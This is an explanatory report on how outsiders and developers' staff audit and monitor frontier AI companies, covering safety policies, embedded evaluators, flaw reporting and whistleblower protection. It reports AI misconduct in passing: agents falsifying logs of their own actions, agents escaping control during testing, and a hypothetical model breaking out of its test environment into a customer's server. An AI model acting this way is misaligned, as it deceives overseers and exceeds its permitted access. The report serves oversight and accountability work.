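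Small breaches are just as hard to see from outside. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It judged the risk minimal. The company could have kept quiet about both lapses, and outsiders would have had no obvious way to discover them.

The monitor can still work out who has seen the redacted material. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the company publishes Risk Reports every three to six months with its overall assessment of the danger, and employees with regular clearance see the unredacted versions. The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers then see almost everything and publish their comments. Anthropic is among those who decide whether the redactions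 are that heavy. A monitor who can't read the redacted pages can ask whether the company applied this test, who decided and why.

### Promises with dates

Some commitments are easier to check. Version 3.0 also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of what Anthropic describes as safety goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of old goals next to their results. In February 2026, for example, the company aimed to have an internal method of finding jailbreaks, tricks that get a model past its safeguards, by 1 January 2027. The method had to match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks.

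Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months early. A monitor can quickly confirm the dates, but checking the wording takes longer. The goal covered safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, while the completion note describes a comparison with bounties on the biological safeguards, run between April and September 2026. Before reporting that Anthropic met its goal, the monitor should look for evidence on the chemical safeguards and ask whether those bounties represent "all" participants. There may be good answers on both points.

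### A filing, a system card and two kinds of doubling

Companies word documents for investors especially carefully, because misleading investors can have legal consequences. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that the company warned in its filing of 2 November that it might be approaching its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. Eight days later it amended the filing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amended version, in which the company had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Yet in the 9 November system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold,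 though it called this assessment uncertain.

Zinner points out that the system card and the filing, which may seem to contradict each other, can both be true because the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company expects its research to go. The distinction could also have practical effects under version 3.0. Outside review depends on a report that covers a highly capable model, but one of the promises to delay also applies when the company "will imminently develop" such a model. A forecast might therefore trigger the promise but not the review.

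To say whether it did, the monitor would have to use the policy in force in November, not version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on an updated threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic had changed the definition before. In version 2.2 it gave a figure of roughly 1,000-fold growth in one year in effective computing power, which combines hardware with better methods. That growth had been about 35-fold a year, so the figure represented two years' growth in one (35 × 35). In version 3.0 Anthropic kept the idea of doubling but left out the figure. Readers then disagreed about whether doubling meant twice the progress or twice the output of each researcher, and in version 3.1 Anthropic confirmed that it meant progress.

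A few days before the amended filing, METR had published its own findings on Anthropic's pace. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is not independent proof that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because METR compared the company's pace with its pace a year before, while the threshold is twice the average for 2018 to 2024. If the earlier pace was 0.8 times that average, doubling it would give 1.6 times, which is short of the threshold. If it was 1.2 times, doubling it would give 2.4 times, which is above the threshold.

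METR needed unreleased test scores, internal estimates and interviews with researchers for this work, none of which a monitor could get from published material. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that heavy redactions made the findings harder for others to check, but argued that full disclosure could help competitors go faster. A monitor who reports the conclusion should attribute it to METR and mention the redactions.

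### Testing a public product without breaking the rules

A monitor can find out whether a model's safeguards work by testing the version that customers use. The main obstacles are legal and practical. A company's terms of service may forbid automatic data collection or "reverse engineering", and a monitor who sends hundreds of prompts with a script could break those terms without meaning any harm.

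Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a 2025 proposal by 34 authors from fields including machine learning, law and security. They argue that many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one company when several have the same problem. Their proposal has four parts:

- a standard flaw report, which identifies the system, the time, the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates;
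- a safe harbour, meaning a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules for testing;
- bounties for flaws of all kinds, including safety flaws as well as security ones;
- a Disclosure Coordination Center that passes reports to everyone affected and decides how long to keep sensitive ones from the public.

For flaws in a model's answers, the paper also calls for figures on how often the problem occurs. For example, a monitor might write 100 prompts in advance, each asking the public coding model for a network attack in small, innocent-looking steps, and find that the model complies with 12. The exact method used earlier for AISI's results puts the true rate for prompts of this kind at about 6% to 20%. This estimate is much more useful to the company than a screenshot, and harder to dismiss. If she had kept rewriting the prompts until 12 of them worked,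 the figure would not show how often the model complies.

The proposal doesn't report a trial, so its main support comes from software security, where bounties and coordinated disclosure are normal practice. A safe harbour protects only the research that the company's rules allow. If they allow only security tests, a researcher who studies bad mental health advice gets no protection. A promise not to sue doesn't bind public prosecutors, and may not stop the company from closing the researcher's account. Monitors need to read the terms before they start, and small groups need access to a lawyer who can read them too.

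### People who were harmed and people who talk

Some harms don't appear in any test. If several small firms complain that a coding model deleted customer records while repairing their software, the monitor should ask each owner to describe what happened from the beginning, before she mentions what others have said. She should then ask for logs, invoices or backups, and find out which version the firm used and what permissions it had given the model. If three firms that don't know each other describe the same sequence of events, she has good evidence of a fault. She still doesn't know how often it happens, because she hasn't heard from the firms that had no problems.

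The owners may also know about harm that an engineer would miss. Perhaps the deletion itself did little harm, but one firm missed payroll the next morning and lost two employees as a result. A test that counts deleted files would record the fault but not most of the damage.

Sources inside a developer need more protection. Whatever whistleblower rules apply inside the company, the monitor should assume that the company can trace documents and messages. She should avoid contacting employees on work devices, describe rather than publish any document that only a few people had, and check whether a seemingly harmless detail, such as the date of a meeting, identifies who was there. Sources may lose their jobs, as OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in autumn 2026 shows. Before a source hands anything over, she should tell him what she can't protect.

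### Two early accounts of what scrutiny needs

Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, made one of the first attempts to list what outside examiners of frontier AI need. They proposed six requirements, which form the acronym ASPIRE:

- Access to models and to information about their development and use.
- A searching attitude, meaning that examiners look for unknown problems instead of working through a checklist.
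- Proportionality, so that riskier models get more scrutiny.
- Independence from the developer.
- Resources, including time, money and computing power.
- Expertise, which no single person or team can have in full.

Apart from searching attitude and expertise, which are qualities of the examiner, the criteria describe conditions she works under and mostly can't control. To make scrutiny independent, Anderljung and colleagues want developers to give up some control over who examines them, what examiners are paid, which questions and methods they use, what they can access, and what happens to the results. By this standard, a monitor is often more independent than a hired auditor because she chooses her own questions and publishes what she likes, but this independence comes with poor access. On resources, the paper recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny before the release of a frontier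 model, whereas some testers now get only days.

The paper also suggests that outside examiners may be closer to scientists than to auditors, because they try to discover things and don't just compare a system with best practice. This describes a monitor's product tests well, but her document work is more like auditing because she compares a company's conduct with its stated promises.

For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini studied what algorithm auditors do in practice. They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations in or near the field, surveyed 152 people anonymously and interviewed ten leading practitioners to identify common methods, obstacles, and points on which auditors agreed or disagreed.

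They made six recommendations. Owners and operators of AI systems should have to undergo independent audits against clear standards, people should be told when an algorithm makes decisions about them, and auditors should have to disclose key findings for peer review. Audits should consider real harm, including through standard incident reports, and should directly involve the people most likely to be harmed. The sixth recommendation was to evaluate auditors formally and perhaps accredit them, although requiring credentials could shut out small groups.

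The study is good evidence of what auditors thought the field needed. It didn't compare audits with and without affected people, so it can't show that involving them uncovers more problems. It also came out before ChatGPT, when the field dealt largely with automated decisions about people, so some of its findings may not apply to models that attack networks.

### Scorecards and their disputes

Scorecards turn this kind of monitoring into numbers or grades. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, the average fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the researchers also changed some indicators and added companies, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. To measure the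 change in disclosure, a reader would need to compare companies scored in both years on the indicators that stayed the same.

The index has been controversial since its first edition in 2023, when Meta's Llama 2 scored 54 and the research model BLOOMZ scored 53, although BLOOMZ's makers had been more open about their data. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, and their colleagues objected that many indicators suited companies with a commercial product and penalised open research projects. They had a point, since an indicator about how a company enforces its usage policy is reasonable for a chatbot with millions of users, but hardly for a model that academics release for anyone to run.

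The Future of Life Institute collects public evidence and companies' answers to a questionnaire for its AI Safety Index, and independent experts then grade each company in six areas. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above C+. Expert graders can recognise a safety policy that looks complete but commits the company to little, which a count of disclosures would miss. However, their grades are harder to reproduce, and the institute itself campaigns for tighter limits on AI. Google DeepMind complained that an earlier 2025 edition did not take all of the company's safety work into account. Graders can't give credit for work they can't see, which is a limitation of the method but also a reason for companies to publish more.

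Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy shows how far two informed graders could differ on the same text. Williams and Freund reacted badly at first but became more positive. They preferred honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep, and they valued the new reports, though these still rely largely on self-reporting. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic was right to admit the change but had still broken promises that people relied on, which would make future trust and coordination harder. The two sides disagree mostly about how much a broken promise should count against better disclosure. Anyone who runs a scorecard has to choose a weight for this, and should publish it and show whether the ranking changes under a different one.

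### Technical depth or knowledge of harm?

Some argue that monitors need deep technical skill because companies could otherwise easily mislead them, and this argument has some merit. A monitor who doesn't understand elicitation may accept a low test score as proof of safety, and one who has never run a test may publish a finding that an engineer can quickly refute. A few such public mistakes could make it easy for developers to ignore monitors as a group.

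The opposing view is that outside examiners already have plenty of engineers but lack people who know how companies behave, what the law requires and how harm reaches people. The comparison of Anthropic's policies supports this. The important discoveries were an exception in a footnote, a shift in what happens under uncertainty and a changed definition. A contract lawyer would probably find these sooner than a machine learning researcher would. Working out the two doublings took arithmetic and attention to baselines, but no programming.

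A monitoring group seems better off starting with knowledge of harms and institutions than with technical skill. Before publication, it can ask an engineer to check a technical claim, which might take an afternoon. Earning the trust of harmed customers or frightened employees takes longer, and without them the group may never learn which claims to check. A group that mainly tests products is an exception. It needs someone on staff who can design a fair test, because a reviewer who comes in at the end can't fix badly chosen prompts.

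## What must developers' own staff be able to do?

Auditors and monitors depend on evidence that the company's staff created and kept. If the engineers who tested the imagined coding model saved only its final scores, an auditor can't find out a year later whether it ever broke into the simulated network. Outside scrutiny therefore relies largely on fairly ordinary work that staff do long before an examiner arrives.

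Engineers train and run the models, which produces most of the evidence. Safety staff design the tests for dangerous abilities and set controls, such as filters, monitoring software and limits on who can use an unreleased model. Internal auditors check whether those controls work, and managers arrange access for outside examiners and answer their questions. In a small team, one person can sensibly do both engineering and safety work, but an internal auditor can't credibly check a control she designed.

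### Engineers: logs and private tests

An engineer should keep the logs of every run, including failed and abandoned ones, with the model version, settings and tools. Suppose she runs a hacking test 60 times and excludes ten runs because a server crashed. Without the logs of those ten runs, nobody could later check whether the model caused the crash. She should keep them with a dated note of her reason so that an auditor can check the exclusion quickly.

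Agents' logs need extra protection because, as METR found at OpenAI, agents sometimes falsify records of their own actions. A separate system can record what the agent does and store the log where the agent can't change it.

The engineer also has to know when to stop routine deletion. California's attorney general served OpenAI an investigative subpoena on 30 September, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Someone who deletes old logs on schedule after such a subpoena could unintentionally destroy evidence.

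Keeping an outside evaluator's private tests out of training data is hard because the evaluator's prompts pass through the company's systems, which may store them, and another team may collect stored conversations as training data months later. Engineers can exclude the evaluator's accounts from data collection, put a unique string of characters in the test files, and search for that string before each training run. The search finds only copies that still contain the string, so the company also has to limit who can read the questions. Anyone who has read them should not choose training data for the ability they test.

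### Safety staff: weaknesses, decisions and incidents

The EU Code already calls for evaluation teams that know the technology and the risk, but examiners also depend on what those teams write down. A useful note on the coding model might state that runs stopped at 10 million tokens, that the simulated network had no defenders, and that one of the four testers expects a higher limit to change the result. An auditor who reads this knows to start with a few longer runs. Such notes tend to be cut as a report is shortened on its way to managers, so the testers should read the summary that managers receive.

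A decision record should list the evidence available when the decision was made, the options, who decided, who disagreed and what would reopen the decision. Staff should write it before they know how the release turns out, because hindsight changes what people remember about their doubts. They also need to know how to escalate a concern. A tester who believes the model has crossed a danger threshold should know whom to tell, how soon that person must answer, and where to go next if no answer comes.

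Staff must take similar care when counting incidents. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the safety of its testing. Xinhua reports that the state alleges OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replies that every major AI lab has this problem and that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to address it. If the state's figures are right, the gap could reflect concealment or different definitions of an incident. Staff can show which explanation is true if they classify incidents by written criteria and record why any were kept private.

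### Managers: giving access without steering

A manager who deals with examiners can easily influence the result without lying. For example, he can give an auditor the final test report she asked for without mentioning a more worrying draft from two days earlier. He should give her an index of what exists and let her choose. He can explain why a log is hard to read, but he shouldn't pick which logs she reads or sit in on interviews uninvited. He should also record each request, the answer and the reason for any refusal, so that the auditor can accurately describe the limits of her access.

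Developers' staff must also be able to decide which non-public information examiners may publish. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote a private report for each participating developer. The developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The manager who approves disclosures has to judge whether publishing each passage would help an attacker or a competitor, or only embarrass the company. This takes enough technical knowledge to make the judgment, or an engineer with no stake in the release who can make it instead.

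### A proposal for internal audit

Internal audit is standard at listed companies and banks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines what it could look like at a frontier developer. The paper found little evidence that existing outside checks covered company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. The EU Code requires its signatories to assign responsibility for assessing their own risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but does not specify who should do the assessment.

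The proposal divides the work into three levels:

| Level | What internal auditors check | How fast findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests of dangerous abilities reflect real behaviour; whether filters block harmful answers | Fast, as models and ways around their safeguards change | High |
| System | Security of the weights, access to unreleased models, logging, monitoring, response to incidents | More slowly | Medium |
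| Governance | Who approves releases, what the board hears, whether the company follows its safety framework | Slowest | Low |

These ratings are judgements based largely on other industries' standards and experience, not measurements at a frontier developer, but they are still useful for hiring. An experienced IT or security auditor could start on the system level fairly soon, while the model level needs scarce AI specialists. A company might cover only governance because it is cheapest, but this can miss technical failures. The paper gives the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and written incident procedures before its 2017 data breach but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

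The internal auditors would report directly to the board, separately from the product and safety teams, and without incentives tied to a launch, which are hard to avoid at a company that pays its staff partly in shares. A chief audit executive would propose an audit plan for the board to approve. Internal auditors are meant to have unrestricted access, including to organisation charts, incident records, interviews, code and raw test results. The technical material gives the best assurance but carries the greatest security risk, so the company has to decide which auditors see it and how.

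Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff an internal audit function. An in-house team knows the company well and keeps its secrets inside the company, but outsiders may doubt the team's independence. A fully outsourced team is quicker to set up and looks more independent, but the company must share its most sensitive information with a provider that may also be selling it consultancy. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which an internal chief audit executive runs the programme and brings in specialists. Companies can change their approach over time. Between 2018 and 2024, the British bank Monzo moved from a fully outsourced function to a shared one and then to a largely in-house one.

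In the mixed arrangement, outside specialists may have to rely on answers checked by internal auditors, without seeing the evidence. This protects secrets, but it makes the specialists' opinions only as reliable as the internal auditors' checks. Internal auditors therefore need enough technical skill to test evidence that they may never be able to show anyone else.

Audits can also lag behind model releases. High-risk areas in other industries are usually audited once a year, but the paper puts the gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so three releases could pass between annual audits. It suggests quarterly or half-yearly audits for the riskiest areas, or after serious incidents, and rapid reviews that give a limited answer in six to eight weeks, though even these could take up half the time between two releases. To inform a release decision, internal auditors probably have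 to check the process while the tests are still running.

### Why the company still needs an external auditor

Suppose an internal auditor discovers that testers gave the coding model too few attempts. She tells the board, which accepts the risk and releases the model. She has done her job, but customers and regulators may never learn what she found. An external auditor with the right to publish could tell them.

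An internal auditor works for the company she examines, however good her reporting line. She has lunch with the people whose work she checks and may share their view of which risks are realistic. If the board is the problem, she has nobody higher in the company to report to. An outsider who depends on the developer for money or access can have similar weaknesses, but she has other clients and colleagues.

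An external auditor can repeat a sample of the internal auditor's work and, if it holds up, rely on the rest in low-risk areas, as financial auditors already do. This requires the internal auditor to keep working papers that a stranger can follow.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to having outside evaluators work inside it with continuing access. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access". The White House Accord later included a general pledge to use external auditors or evaluators.

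Anthropic announced Accenture as its first partner six days later. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic will pay directly for Accenture's contributions, though it said funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to CNBC.

Publication rights were harder to settle. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic became more open during the talks, and announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started work. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: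 METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the five arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, already at work | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, with their written reasoning; selected tests and transcripts |
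| Staff | Anthropic encourages them to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves in advance whom assessors can talk to | OpenAI approves in advance whom assessors can talk to |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings; it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions and no results on internal-only models may appear |

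METR's arrangement at Anthropic is much closer to the September promises, but it is an exception. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access and has so far put only METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, does narrow reviews and needs approval to publish.

At OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI concedes that this scope is narrower than METR proposed. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. That work may be valuable, but it is closer to engineering support than to an audit.

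Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, makes the same criticism of the whole programme and notes that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say on much of the investigation. OpenAI answers that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

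Starting with pilots is reasonable, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. A more serious gap, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An auditor would normally check this first.

The new arrangements also require new skills from staff. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend, attesting to it requires someone at OpenAI to find out what happened, write a precise statement and sign it. If the company declines, Apollo can report the refusal. The engineer can also help by telling Apollo which record would prove the point without an attestation.

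### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes posts in which he wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he communicated with METR, and that it gave him no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed he was really dismissed for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning.

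Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the researchers maintain that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*. Wang warned that staff would now think they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside groups.

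OpenAI says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company refers to a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter describes and denies that it has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It did not specify the breach, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

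These statements don't settle who is right. Talking to METR could have been Korbak's job, and a particular message could still have broken a rule. OpenAI could equally have applied a vague rule to people it found inconvenient. To decide, an independent reviewer would need the messages, the policy in force at the time, any permission the three had, and examples of how OpenAI treated others who did similar things. California's lawsuit may not produce an answer, because it concerns the security of OpenAI's testing, not the dismissals.

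The three have since criticised the terms of the November programme. According to thezvi, they regard it as a retreat from Altman's promise and say it lets OpenAI easily hide what it wants to. Balesni recalled that in his last week at the company, outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access.

### What staff must know before they disclose anything

*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, describes a letter asking OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. Staff at any developer need such rules in writing. Permission to speak to an evaluator doesn't necessarily cover sharing every document, and a rule against sharing "sensitive information" hardly helps an engineer who can't tell whether a failed test is sensitive.

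Company rules are only part of it. Whether the law protects a disclosure can depend on what the employee reveals, to whom, and where she works. Before she shares anything, she should be able to answer these questions:

- What does the document contain besides evidence of the risk, such as customer data or details that would help an attacker, and can she leave those out?
- Does company policy allow her to give it to this person, and if not, does the law protect her anyway?
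- Must she first report the problem internally, and can she prove that she did?
- What has she signed about confidentiality or criticism of the company?
- Which lawyer can advise her personally? The company's lawyers act for the company.

An engineer who notices that the coding model's system card omits two successful break-ins might tell her manager, the internal auditor, a board committee, a regulator, an embedded evaluator or a journalist. Telling the embedded evaluator, who sits nearby and may seem the easiest choice, may not legally count as a report to an authority, even if the company encourages such conversations. A short course can teach staff this distinction, but an employee with a real case still needs legal advice.

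### When speaking carries a penalty

Training can't protect staff from being penalised for speaking out. OpenAI made some departing employees believe that they had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or lose shares they had already earned. In 2024 it released most of them from the promise, apologised, and said it had never taken the shares away, according to NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*. An employee who fully understood her rights might still have signed, because she stood to lose so much.

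Windows Central's *13 former and current OpenAI employees* lists four commitments that thirteen current and former employees of AI companies asked developers to make. Developers would end agreements that ban criticism about risk; give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body; foster a culture that allows open criticism; and not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The last is the hardest for a company to accept, since an employee could misjudge both the risk and whether other channels have failed. But without some protection of this kind, a company could keep a justified warning from the public by ignoring it.

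The dismissals can frighten staff even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because colleagues can't see the evidence and have to guess which conversations are safe. It would help to give dismissed employees specific reasons in writing and to let someone outside the management line review any dismissal that involves contact with evaluators. METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, but NPR reports that if an OpenAI employee approaches Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who wants to report her manager would therefore risk the company learning that she came forward.

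## Which values do auditors need, and can rules replace them?

An evaluator who works under a rule like Apollo's still has choices. If an OpenAI engineer stops her in a corridor, she can tell him about the rule before he says anything, or wait until he is halfway through his story. If she waits, she may get a useful hint and he may lose his job, and the company would probably never know which she chose.

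Professional codes cover choices like this under headings such as independence and candour. Before anyone can assess an auditor on these values, someone has to describe them as conduct that a colleague or supervisor could observe.

| Value | What an observer could check | A breach |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | She lists her past jobs, shares, family ties and job offers before each audit, and steps aside if one could sway her | She discusses a job with the developer while drafting the report |
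| Professional scepticism | Her file shows how she tested each important claim and what would have changed her mind | She accepts a manager's explanation for missing logs because it sounds reasonable |
| Candour | Her report gives damaging findings, and the limits of her own work, as much prominence as the rest | She puts the one successful break-in in an appendix |
| Confidentiality | She shares secrets only with people entitled to them, and reports her own slips | She names an unreleased model to a friend at another company |
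| Fairness to the company | She lets it correct facts, records its objections and keeps to the criteria she set beforehand | She raises the standard after seeing the result |

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes the organisation's confidentiality practices in detail. METR assigns information one of six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows whose model it is. New staff practise answering awkward questions in live mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. The policy also covers less obvious leaks, such as a meeting name on a room display, a bet on a public prediction market, or confirming that METR does *not* have access to something.

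A supervisor could test a recruit on most of this in an afternoon. Scepticism is much harder to check because there is no record of the questions an auditor failed to ask.

### When the values conflict

METR's staff may use only public information when they comment on AI companies. Suppose a staff member knows of an unreleased model that could shut down a hospital's network, and a legislator asks her whether any existing model could. If she says that no public model can, her answer is true but misleading. "I can't discuss that" is better, but it protects the secret only if she also says it when she has nothing to hide.

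The case is harder when the auditor has promised not to publish a serious finding. Suppose the auditor of the imagined coding model discovers that an internal version escaped its test environment and entered a customer's server. She has signed an agreement not to disclose anything about unreleased models. The developer says it has fixed the fault and wants the incident left out of the public report.

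She can first ask to publish the finding without the confidential details. The sentence "an internal model gained unauthorised access to an outside system" would hardly help an attacker. If the managers refuse, she can go to the board. If the board refuses too, she shouldn't sign a report that would mislead the public by omitting this fact. She can withdraw, and ask her own lawyer whether a regulator or the customer is entitled to know. Breaking the agreement on her own judgement is a last resort, because she could be wrong about the danger and other developers might shut auditors out. But keeping quiet also harms the customer, who may not know that anyone entered the server.

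How much an auditor can tell readers about redactions depends largely on the terms she negotiated before starting. SecureBio does not let developers redact results to hide poor performance, and it tells readers whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR's terms at Anthropic allow it to say publicly that cuts were excessive, as long as it doesn't reveal what they contained. Either clause would let the auditor at least warn readers that something important was missing.

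Good relations with a company can weaken these protections even when no one breaks a rule. METR offered participants in its early 2026 risk report a "silent exit" option, and it acknowledges that its need for strong working relationships influenced the decision. If the option lets a company leave without public notice, as the name suggests, readers can't tell whether an absent company never took part or left because it disliked what it saw.

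METR handled fairness better in that project. It sent the participating companies a draft a week before publication, explicitly as a notice, not a request for approval, and made minor edits for accuracy. They could correct mistakes but had no formal opportunity to negotiate the conclusions.

### What evaluators have asked for

Evaluators have started to write down the terms they want to work under. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, planned to release a standard at its public launch in San Diego, according to Transluce's event page, *AI Evaluator Forum*. The standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Organisations adopt it voluntarily and answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest.

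More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter to the AI companies in September 2026. Jefferson Public Radio reports that it urges the companies to rely on evaluators with full editorial control and to give several groups the same access as their own safety employees. This is probably the forum's open letter on embedding evaluators, which makes very similar requests. SecureBio's practices apply AEF-1 to its own work and add some rules.

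| | AEF-1 | September letter | SecureBio's practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial control | Evaluators have autonomy in their analysis | Evaluators have full editorial control | SecureBio chooses the methods and controls the text; developers can identify confidential business information for redaction |
| Access | Sufficient access and resources; often at least 20 business days | Several groups, each with the access of the company's safety staff | Requests a version close to release and one without safeguards; states what it received |
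| Payment | A conflict of interest to minimise | Evaluators disclose and mitigate conflicts | Sometimes asks for its costs, never accepts money that depends on the result, and discloses the funding or lack of it |
| Disclosure | Transparent methods and results, with protection for sensitive information | Meaningful disclosure of conflicts | Publishes tests, settings, results, length of access and corrections; withholds dangerous details |

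SecureBio's practices are the most useful of these to a reader checking a particular report, and they also protect the tests. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and compares a model's scores on them with its scores on the shared tasks, which can show whether the model has learned the shared ones. It reports only overall scores so that developers can't train for individual tasks.

But an evaluator can publish good practices and still lack the power to make developers follow them. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to NPR. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and received four days, a fifth of the period that AEF-1 describes as often necessary. SecureBio disclosed this, so AEF-1 worked as a rule about disclosure, but it didn't secure a minimum period of access.

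SecureBio's work at Anthropic raises a similar doubt. SecureBio's practices provide for publishing its own reports, but at its access tier, Anthropic's lowest, it needs the company's approval to do so. This requirement is compatible with those practices only if Anthropic withholds approval solely to keep confidential or dangerous information private.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and that evaluators can only decide how much dignity to keep in the terms they accept. Character matters because an evaluator can refuse a test limited to four days, though the model may then reach the public without any outside testing.

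### Conflicts that disclosure doesn't cure

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 has large gaps. He imagines Andy, who co-founds an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, and leaves to start an evaluation group. Their father has a stake in the company, and his charity funds the group. During an evaluation, his sister offers Andy a job at four times his salary, with equity to replace what he gave up.

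According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. The standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them, and it allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The forum behind the standard could close most of these gaps with a longer questionnaire and a few prohibitions. California's new law already bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company they are auditing, but they could still do so after signing the report.

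His point about future access is more serious. An evaluator who hopes to test the next model has a reason to go easy on this one, and no policy of her own can remove that incentive. METR, for example, has dealt with the more obvious conflicts. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Yet, as NPR reports, it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

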